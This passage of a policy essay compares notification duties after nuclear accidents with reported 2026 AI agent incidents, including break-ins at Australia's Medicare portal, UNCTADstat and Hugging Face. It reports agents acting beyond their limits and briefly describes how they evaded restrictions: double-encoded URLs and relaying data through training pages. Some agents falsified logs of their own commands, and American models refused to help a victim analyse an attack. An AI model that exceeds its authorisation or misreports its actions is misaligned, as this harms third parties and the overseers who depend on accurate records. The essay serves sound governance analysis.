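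About two-thirds of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the break-in, so even the strictest deadline would have brought the news to Australia 55 days after it happened. OpenAI said it spent the 29 days after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the review involved 50 petabytes of data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. The amount of data explains why the break-in was hard to find, but not why OpenAI waited a month after finding it. Lehane conceded that the company should have been much quicker. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived.

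The Australian government then lost several more days. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public. Staff checked it once a day and first saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's cyber intelligence agency), and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

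The public had to wait even longer. On 18 September, the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Secrecy made sense while the portal was online and vulnerable, but staff had taken it down nine days before the announcement.

### Australia's review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review on the day of the announcement. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on reporting duties and thresholds, on what AI firms should have to share during an incident, and on whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. They also linked the review to Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents.

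On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of them. One is for the government to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Another suggests protecting developers who report incidents and near misses. The third is for officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that does harm and take no reasonable steps to stop the harm.

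Albanese went further and announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government has not published the review's findings or said how quickly companies will have to report incidents.

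OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the break-in. The Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI apologised, and both it and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report. They acknowledged that notification was voluntary (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

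A national law can fill much of this gap when the company does business in the country. Australia can fine OpenAI, which has customers and staff there, whereas Austria could not threaten the operators of Chernobyl with a fine in 1986. Such laws work less well for small countries that a lab could leave at little cost, and they don't work at all against a lab with no presence in the country.

### The United Nations as a victim

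UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) disclosed a related case a few days after Australia did. OpenAI had notified the agency that a "rogue AI model" had targeted its statistics site, UNCTADstat, more than 16,000 times between April and June. Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026) reports that the agency lost no confidential information and its service kept running. UNCTAD still called for mandatory reporting.

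An outside researcher, Rowan Howard-Jones, reconstructed the agents' activity with data from the research organisation Transluce. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the agents sent requests through Urlquery, a service that inspects web pages for users. They got around one restriction by encoding a word in the address twice. They also used Google training pages, built to demonstrate a common security flaw, to pass data from UNCTAD's servers to places where they could read it.

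The 16,000 requests averaged about 235 a day over 68 days, which a public website can easily handle, and the data was meant for publication. UNCTAD's complaint is therefore less about harm than about the agents' methods and UNCTAD's reliance on OpenAI to explain them.

### The 1986 duties rewritten for AI

The Early Notification Convention answers a few practical questions, and each answer has a rough equivalent for AI agents.

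| Question | 1986 convention | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | The state where the accident happens | Whoever runs the agent, and then that party's government |
| What triggers a report? | A release that may cross a border and affect safety in another state | An agent's unauthorised entry into, or serious interference with, a system in another country |
| Who receives it? | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The system's owner, its government's contact point and an international body |
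| How fast? | "Forthwith", with details to follow "promptly" | A short first notice within 24 hours of discovery, then updates |
| What does it contain? | Facility, cause, radioactive material, weather, measurements, protective steps | Model, times, method of entry, data read or changed, whether access continues, steps taken |

The convention places its duty on states, which can be expected to know about a reactor explosion on their territory but not about what agents do inside a private company's test. If the lab has to tell its own government, which then tells the victim's government, each step adds delay and another chance for someone to decide that the incident is too minor or embarrassing to report. Requiring the lab to notify the victim directly would be faster, but a treaty binds private companies only through national law, so each state that joined would have to pass such a law.

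It is also not always clear which company should report. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test that an outside lab ran, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The lab ran the agent and might have had better records, while Google understood the model. If anyone can download a model, its developer may have no records. Requiring whoever runs the agent to report covers these cases, but a small operator is much less likely than a frontier lab to notice that something went wrong.

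### Choosing a trigger

A trigger based on harm would have excluded both the Medicare and UNCTAD incidents. A trigger based on any entry into non-public files would include the Medicare break-in but probably not the UNCTAD requests, since nobody has confirmed a breach. A trigger based on any significant action outside an agent's limits would include both. It would also have covered the takeover of a dormant German wiki by OpenAI's agents in the spring of 2026. According to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI knew about the takeover and said nothing, on the ground that it was not a security incident.

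The widest trigger produces the most reports. OpenAI's review covered billions of agent runs. Suppose that it covered 5 billion, and that one run in 10 million interfered improperly with somebody else's system. That gives

5,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 500 notices

from a single company. Most would concern something like a few hundred unwanted requests to a public website, and a government that received them all could easily overlook the serious ones. A workable agreement would probably ask for immediate notice of unauthorised entry and let labs report the rest in periodic batches. Labs would then have to decide which incidents go in which group, and would be the first judges of their own cases, as states are under the 1986 convention.

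A test of whether an incident crosses a border is much less selective for AI than for reactors. An agent with internet access can reach a server in any country as easily as a nearby one, so nearly every serious incident could qualify.

### Finding the victim and being believed

After a nuclear accident, weather forecasts show which countries the radioactive cloud will probably reach, and so which governments to call. An AI agent leaves a list of network addresses, which may belong to a cloud company, an intermediary such as Urlquery, or a customer of either. OpenAI took four days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack, even after the victim had published a warning. If the deadline for notification started only when the lab identified the victim, the lab could delay it by investigating slowly. Starting the deadline when the lab first sees unexplained activity outside its own network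 would prevent this, but the first notice might have to go to a central body because nobody would yet know whom to warn.

The recipient also has to believe the notice. OpenAI emailed a public inbox to say that a stranger's software could run commands on a government server. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the inbox received hoaxes. Verified contact points would help a great deal, as they do under article 7 of the 1986 convention. In 2024, governments set up a similar United Nations directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents, but they built it for states to contact one another, so companies would need a separate way to report incidents.

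The contents of OpenAI's email were fairly good. OpenAI explained how the agent had got in and what it had read and written, reported finding no continuing access, and offered supporting evidence. Services Australia, the victim, checked some of this against its own logs. But only OpenAI's records could show why the agent had acted or whether it had tried other systems. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents had falsified records of their own commands, so even an honest lab can pass on wrong information.

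Details of a break-in that help defenders can also help attackers repeat it. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke has said that the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation has fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. The Medicare portal stayed online for 135 hours after OpenAI's email arrived, so by his figure criminals would have had ample time to use the same flaw if the email had been public from the start. The Early Notification Convention lets states mark information as confidential, and an AI agreement would have to allow the same for technical details, with a limit on how long they could be kept secret.

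### Without an alarm like Forsmark's

Sweden could confront Moscow in April 1986 because it had its own measurements of the fallout. Australian officials had no comparable evidence because their systems did not detect the break-in, and Albanese asked the investigators to find out why.

Howard-Jones's work on UNCTADstat shows that outsiders can sometimes find evidence of which lab was involved. Some of the agents' requests carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", which pointed towards OpenAI much as the isotopes had pointed to a reactor. But he depended on traces that the agents happened to leave with an intermediary, and he could not establish exactly what their tasks were. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which distributes software packages. A lab that expects outsiders to find such traces has more reason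 to report early.

Governments could make AI agents easier to trace by requiring them to identify themselves. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for AI systems in 2024, and websites can already check a cryptographic signature attached to a request. A signature would make a well-behaved agent easy to trace, but an agent that sends its requests through another service, as the ones at UNCTADstat did, may lose the signature on the way. The method is therefore weakest for the agents that most need tracing. A lab could also record all outgoing traffic in a log that its agents cannot alter and give an outside body access to it. Such a log would be closer to a radiation monitor, but it would sit inside the company, which would have to agree to it or be forced to.

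### Proposals for faster notice

Alejandro Ortega's 2025 paper *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that American AI companies report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours. He bases the proposal on domestic rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Before releasing a frontier system, a company would have to explain in a "national security case" why the system is safe enough, and after an incident the agency would help change the company's safety procedures. This would give the agency more power than the 1986 convention gives the IAEA, which has no authority over repairs. But the regime covers systems after release, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal ran mostly or entirely on internal models. It would also do little for a victim in another country, who would depend on the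 US government to pass on the report.

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said on 13 October that Singapore and other countries had asked the major AI firms to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. OpenAI replied two days later that it would notify affected organisations immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it did not commit to a deadline. Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others "just want to know as soon as we know".

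The 1986 convention deals with this problem by calling for a brief first message and leaving the analysis for later. A government should resist OpenAI's condition that it must first be confident, because in August the company already had a record of the break-in and spent the next month becoming more certain about it. A short message on 12 August, saying that an agent had probably entered the portal, would have let Services Australia take the portal offline four weeks earlier.

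Lehane also supports common international standards, with each government setting its own deadline. Common standards for the content of reports look achievable, since the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, published a shared format for AI incident reports in February 2025. Different deadlines are a nuisance for a company with victims in ten countries, but in practice it would follow the strictest one everywhere, because no government would like to be told a day after its neighbour.

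Two other proposals for AI incidents are a rapid-response network, in Just Security, and a hotline between governments, in Lawfare. The network is useful when a victim needs technical help, and the hotline matters most when one government might suspect that the other ordered the attack.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Australia had no reason to think that the United States was spying on its Medicare statistics. China might suspect American spying if an American lab's agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, and the United States might suspect China if the positions were reversed. The lab's claim that its agent did it by accident would do little to allay that suspicion, because a spy would want the victim to believe the same thing.

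After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides were to hold their next exchange by November. Agreeing to set up a channel is a smaller step than requiring countries to use it, and the 1986 convention was valuable largely because it required countries to give notice of accidents.

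In a 1971 agreement on nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems if the objects could create such a risk. The second promise may be the more useful model for AI, because it lets the country that detects something strange ask about it before anyone knows the cause.

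Earlier channels between governments have a mixed record. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk centres for messages about cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration reportedly used that link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election, but the interference had already had its effect. China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline can correct a misunderstanding when both governments want it to. For an AI incident, they would also need evidence that a sceptical opponent could check, such as reliably dated logs, and a lab may not want to give those to a rival power.

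### Who could help a victim abroad

Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with American AI models, but they refused, so it used a Chinese one. Models trained to refuse requests about hacking cannot easily distinguish a victim studying an attack from a criminal planning one. Labs could fix this quickly by approving emergency responders in advance and giving them models that will examine attack code. A victim that uses a foreign company's online service for the analysis also sends that company a detailed account of its weaknesses. Running a downloaded model on its own machines keeps the evidence there.

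Human experts from abroad need a victim's permission to work on its systems, and their access is normally lawful once they have it. American military specialists spent several months on Albanian government networks in 2022, at Albania's invitation, after a cyberattack that both countries blamed on Iran. The European Union has gone further and set up a reserve of private security firms that member states can call on in a major cyber incident.

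A victim can give helpers permission to search only its own computers. The agents in the July attack had also used Modal, a cloud company, and helpers could not search its machines without its consent or a legal order. Breaking into the lab's network to stop an agent would be a crime in most countries, even for the victim. Only those who run the agent, or authorities with legal power over them, can lawfully switch it off. A victim in Australia therefore most needs help from San Francisco. The Australian Signals Directorate arranged a call with OpenAI's security team there for 22 September, 12 days after the email. The delay did no harm because the agent had long since stopped.

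Existing cybercrime treaties are poorly suited to AI incidents. The Budapest Convention of 2001, which the United States and Australia have joined and China has not, requires members to keep contact points open around the clock, but these serve criminal investigations. The American law on computer intrusion requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access, which is difficult when no person chose the target. In Australia the police never opened a case. A request for help that depends on a suspected crime may fail when nobody meant any harm.

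Under the Assistance Convention of 1986, a country can request help without suspecting a crime. An AI version could let Australia ask the United States to have a lab stop its agents and preserve its logs. The American government would have to answer promptly but could refuse, as states can under the 1986 text. The liability rules would need more changes. The 1986 convention makes the country that receives help pay if a foreign team accidentally damages something, and most teams come from governments. For AI, the best-qualified team may come from the lab whose agent caused the damage. If OpenAI wiped a server while cleaning up after its own agent, Australia would have little reason to protect it from a claim, though it might reasonably offer that protection to engineers from Anthropic or Google.

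## What the nuclear cases predict for an incident at one country's AI lab

Chernobyl led to two treaties within six months, but two severe nuclear accidents in the autumn of 1957 got almost no international response. Governments that want an agreement on AI incidents would overestimate the chance of an accident bringing one about if they considered only the accidents that changed policy.

### Kyshtym and Windscale

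On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet Union's Mayak plutonium plant in the southern Urals after its cooling system failed. The explosion released about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity. Most of it fell nearby, but the wind carried about a tenth of it up to 300 kilometres. The authorities moved more than 10,000 people over the next two years, mostly without telling them why. Mayak's closed city did not appear on maps, so the accident was named after Kyshtym, a nearby town. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the accident in a British magazine in 1976, and the Soviet government admitted it in 1989. The CIA had known of an accident there since about 1960 and had also kept it secret.

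On 10 October 1957 staff at Windscale, in north-west England, found that fuel was burning inside a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. They put the fire out with water the next day. The fire released about a thousandth as much iodine-131 as Chernobyl later did, and officials banned milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland. Later estimates, based on the assumption that even tiny doses carry some risk, attribute about 240 cancers to the release, perhaps 100 of them fatal.

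Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was trying to persuade the United States to resume sharing nuclear weapons secrets. He published a summary of the official inquiry but withheld the full report, which came out in 1988. Parliament set up a licensing system and an inspectorate for reactors in July 1959, but exempted the authority that ran Windscale. The IAEA had opened in 1957, yet neither accident led to a treaty.

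### The cases compared

The table's last column counts the days until a government or treaty first imposed a new rule or order on sites other than the accident site. It leaves out evacuations and food bans. For the AI incidents, the count starts on 11 July 2026, when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

| Case | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Concealment | Existing regulator | Drafts ready | Substitutes | Organised opposition | Days to first binding measure |
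|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | Over 10,000 people moved | None known | 32 years | None independent | None known | None for plutonium | Not allowed | No public measure |
| Windscale, 1957 | Perhaps 100 deaths over decades | Traces of fallout | Full report withheld for 30 years | None independent | None known | Newer reactors next door | Little | About 640 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | None | No, but early confusion | Yes | Plans for evacuation zones (1978) | Coal | Strong | 40 |
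| Chernobyl, 1986 | Dozens of known deaths, 116,000 evacuated | Contaminated food across Europe | Almost 3 days | State body, not independent | IAEA guidelines (1984–85) | Coal and gas in much of Europe | Strong in West Germany, not allowed at home | 184 (treaty) |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Over 150,000 displaced, 2,300 hardship deaths | Very little | Operator avoided the word "meltdown" for two months | Yes, but captured | Germany's 2002 closure law | Imported fuel, German coal | Strong in Germany | About 5 (Germany) |
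| AI incidents, 2026 | Break-ins, no injuries | Government and UN websites | Australia told 29 days after discovery | None in the US that can suspend a model | State laws, bills in Congress | Older and rival models | Growing but divided | None by early December, over 140 days |

The amount of harm an accident causes is a poor predictor of how quickly the response comes. Kyshtym displaced thousands of people and led to no public rule. Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody, but on 7 May 1979 the NRC began issuing orders that kept reactors from the same manufacturer shut until their owners had made changes.

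Whether somebody already had the power to act seems to matter more. The NRC could issue orders under existing law, and so could the German states that shut reactors in March 2011. Britain had to create its inspectorate by statute, which took 21 months.

Chernobyl was the only accident that did serious harm abroad, and the only one that led to treaties within a year. Soviet secrecy may also have helped bring about the treaties, because it lasted long enough to anger neighbouring countries before the accident became known. The Kyshtym accident stayed secret, so other governments never came under pressure to respond. Decisions to close reactors permanently, such as Germany's in 2011, required other sources of power and organised opposition.

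These patterns could easily be coincidences. Three of the five nuclear accidents led to a binding measure within a year and two did not. There are ten ways to choose two cases out of five, so a meaningless factor that was absent from exactly two of them would have a one in ten chance of picking out the slow pair. The table has seven columns of possible causes. If all seven were meaningless in this way and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would fit perfectly is

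1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

Both slow cases happened in 1957, at weapons plants, under governments that wanted secrecy. Any of those facts could explain the slow response, which makes the evidence even weaker.

A 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, is not in the table but fits the pattern, though one more case adds only a little evidence. Workers accidentally started a chain reaction, and two of them died. Japan already regulated such plants, and parliament passed a law on nuclear emergencies within three months, but no treaty followed.

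### A contained break-in at home

Suppose an American lab's agent breaks into another American company and copies some private data. The lab stops it two days later, and nobody is hurt. This is close to what happened at Hugging Face, so the prediction partly describes a past event, and only the next such incident can test it.

The federal government would probably ask for information and publish more advice, which is mostly what it did in October. That month, the White House task force "called on" companies to disclose incidents, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). More incidents of the same kind might not change this response. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of cases of similar misbehaviour at frontier labs.

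American states are likely to move first. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and that many candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance. On 18 November, California published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency responses (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The European Union could move even faster because it already has a regulator that can impose fines. Herbosch (2026) warns in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that although the Act covered the Hugging Face attack, it may not cover future incidents.

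The industry would pause some work and issue statements. The day after OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and about 150 other firms released an open letter, OpenAI's *collective cyberdefense*, asking governments to pay for better defences at places such as hospitals and water utilities. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* notes that the letter contains no deadlines. Diplomats would hold international talks but sign no binding agreement.

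The prediction is wrong if, within a year of such an incident, Congress lets an agency suspend a frontier model or the labs accept an inspector who can stop their training. But voters have just elected a Congress that is more willing to regulate AI, so a law passed in 2027 might have passed without the incident. A bill that had stalled before the incident and passed soon after it would be better evidence that the incident caused the change.

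### A harmful break-in abroad, reported late

Suppose an AI agent from an American lab disables hospital computers in two European countries for four days, and several patients die because their treatment is delayed. The lab works out what happened within a week but tells nobody for another month.

The European Union would use its existing powers. Under the AI Act, it could fine a lab up to €600 million if the lab's turnover were €20 billion. It would probably also tighten the reporting rules, and it has a draft to build on. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that in October the EU's member governments agreed a position on national contact points for cybersecurity and data incidents, with measures to coordinate notices across borders.

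In Washington, a federal duty to report would be the easiest concession, since the largest labs already say they would accept one. The companies would agree on emergency contacts and perhaps share more about their failures, though a lab being sued by bereaved families would be careful about what it put in writing.

In this scenario, the United States and its allies would likely sign a notification agreement, probably within two years. This would take longer than in 1986, when the drafters could start from guidelines governments had already negotiated. The agreement would almost certainly exempt military and intelligence AI agents, as the 1986 agreement exempted nuclear weapons from the duty to report.

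If two years passed without an agreement even among allies, harm abroad would seem to matter less than the Chernobyl case suggests. The 1986 treaties may then have owed more to Gorbachev, or to the nuclear industry's need to reassure voters. The prediction would underestimate cooperation if the United States accepted compulsory foreign inspections of its labs. Governments refused compulsory inspections of reactor safety after both Chernobyl and Fukushima.

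### An incident with many deaths

None of the accidents in the table killed hundreds of people within days, so this prediction goes well beyond the evidence. Suppose agents from one lab cause power and water systems to fail in ten countries, and 5,000 people die.

Governments would order the lab's systems switched off within days, even if their legal authority was doubtful. A German court later ruled one of the 2011 reactor closures unlawful, but the reactor never restarted. Congress would probably pass a licensing or shutdown law within months, because members have already drafted several bills. Tam's *United States* lists proposals from both parties for audits, pre-release tests and ways to suspend dangerous systems. Some countries would ban advanced agents, at least for essential services. Such a ban would cost less than closing reactors if companies could go back to older software.

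Other labs would stop their riskiest work, out of fear or because insurers had withdrawn cover. A treaty on notification and assistance would follow quickly, and the United States and China might agree on some limits for training the most powerful models. Each country would still keep its own labs and military systems.

This assumes that governments know the deaths were an accident. If one of them suspected a deliberate attack by another state, it might retaliate before anyone had examined the logs. A lab or government that expected retaliation would also have a strong reason to hide its role.

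The prediction is wrong if the United States and China both let an international body approve or stop their largest training runs within five years of the disaster, or if neither country adopts a new binding rule within a year.

### Would a disaster bring international control?

No reactor accident has brought nuclear power under international control. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, states promised to share information and discuss one another's safety reports, but each still licensed its own reactors. The Baruch Plan of 1946, the proposal that came closest to an international monopoly, followed the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and it failed.

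Hiroshima made radical ideas respectable for a time. Hatz cites research by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 powerful people seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not come into force until 1970, and it let five states keep their bombs. Hatz also cites Benjamin Boudreaux, who argues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. The Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed to lock in America's lead. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* reports that China has read recent calls for an AI slowdown in the same way.

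The best counter-argument is that a failure of advanced AI could threaten every state. Most of the harm from a reactor accident falls on the country around it, so a government can protect its people by improving or closing its own plants. Regulating its own AI labs would not be enough if the next disaster could start in a rival country's lab. Also, only a few companies can build the most capable models, which should make those companies easier to supervise than hundreds of reactors.

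Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, sees a passing resemblance between the race of the United States and China and a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. He thinks a more apt model may be Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and crash if neither swerves. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case for cooperation, because each side prefers to keep racing whatever the other does, but an accident could change even that game. Take two states and some invented numbers. A catastrophe would cost each state 10,000 units. Its yearly probability is 2 per cent if both race, 1.6 per cent if one does and 0.4 per cent if neither does. A state that races alone gains 150 units from its lead, and the other loses 150. If the rival has stopped, stopping too reduces the expected loss by

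(0.016 − 0.004) × 10,000 = 120

This is less than 150, so the state keeps racing. Now suppose that an accident convinces both governments that every one of these risks is twice as high. The benefit of stopping rises to 240, which is more than the lead is worth. But if the rival is still racing, stopping first saves only

(0.040 − 0.032) × 10,000 = 80

and costs 150. Each state would now stop if it were sure that the other had stopped, and would carry on if it were not.

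A disaster could therefore make joint limits attractive in a way that no reactor accident did, provided each side could check on the other. Hatz describes work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification might be manageable if inspectors concentrate on advanced chips. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium, and a finished model can leak. Agreed limits with inspections would also fall well short of a monopoly, which would require both states to hand over their labs. The small number of companies makes a handover technically easier, but both governments regard those companies as national assets.

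Current proposals are much more modest. On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter about AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents, with the register eventually made public. They also want labs to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

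LeCun may be right that the cause was an engineering failure, but containment standards are meant for such failures. The register has the best nuclear precedent of the letter's requests. From 1980 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and later the IAEA, ran a system through which regulators shared confidential reports of reactor mishaps. Governments may resist a public version for AI. Binding containment standards would meet the same sovereignty objections as binding reactor standards did.

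### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika translated into Russian, argues that the nuclear analogy makes efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons look more successful than they were. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes largely under American pressure, while India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs anyway. The essay adds that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima, and that this year's incidents are too remote from most people's lives to keep politicians under pressure.

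The first point is persuasive, and it suggests that control of AI after a disaster would look more like powerful states restricting others than like a world authority. The second is less convincing. Hardly anyone was hurt at Three Mile Island, but the changes that followed continued for years because an agency with legal powers kept working on them. Voters are not indifferent to AI either. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But the question combined AI with data centres, so some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

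Other critics worry that the comparison misdirects effort. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. The reactor cases support these critics, since domestic regulators made nearly all the changes to how plants run. In Hatz's review, too, the research on domestic safety rules is fairly optimistic, while proposals for an "IAEA for AI" attract heavy criticism.

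*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also warns against too much regulation. It argues that public backlash derailed nuclear power and that one large disaster could do the same to AI. It says that Three Mile Island was associated with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl. These figures probably exaggerate the accidents' effects. American reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and Zsuzsanna Csereklyei's study found no effect of the accident on construction starts worldwide.

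CNAS is right that public opinion can turn against a technology. More than half of Americans supported more nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. But CNAS concludes that Washington should do more to prevent a disaster, so its warning is not an argument against safety rules.

### Which differences matter

The fact that private companies develop AI matters less in a comparison with reactors than in one with nuclear weapons. A private utility owned Three Mile Island, and the NRC still regulated it. Critics of the nuclear analogy often point out that states built the bomb. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* stresses that AI executives have no democratic mandate, whereas voters choose the president who controls American nuclear weapons.

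A major difference between reactors and AI models is that models can be copied. Every reactor stays in one place, so after an accident a regulator can find the others of the same design. If a lab keeps a faulty model on its own servers, it can withdraw every copy at once, which is much easier than repairing dozens of reactors. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so rules that work well for hosted models may do almost nothing about downloaded ones.

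AI also changes faster than regulators usually work. Some American reactors didn't get the water gauge that the NRC requested in 1979 until about five years later, but it was still useful then. OpenAI had shut down the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before METR and Redwood could test it. Rules about logs, containment and reporting should last longer than rules written for one model's faults, which could be out of date before they take effect.

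AI's military value is probably the largest obstacle to international agreements. The 1957 accidents at Windscale and Kyshtym happened at weapons plants, and the British and Soviet governments put their weapons programmes ahead of telling the public what had happened. Governments were more willing to discuss civilian power stations in 1986, after Chernobyl. Frontier AI is a commercial product that governments also want for intelligence and war, so they might respond to a serious accident in a military system more as they did in 1957 than in 1986.

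The lack of a power to suspend matters most for a domestic response, and it is the only one of the differences that Congress could remove. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licences before release. It also reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic that month that it needed export licences for two families of models, because researchers had got around their safeguards. An export licence gives the government some control over who can receive a model abroad, but the break-ins of 2026 happened mainly during tests and internal use.

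Anthropic has drafted a bill that would go further. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Under a test like that, the NRC would have struggled to keep similar reactors shut in May 1979, because the accident at Three Mile Island had injured nobody.

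A rival bill would grant powers closer to the NRC's. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems the department considers capable of "catastrophic harm". Its bipartisan sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face.
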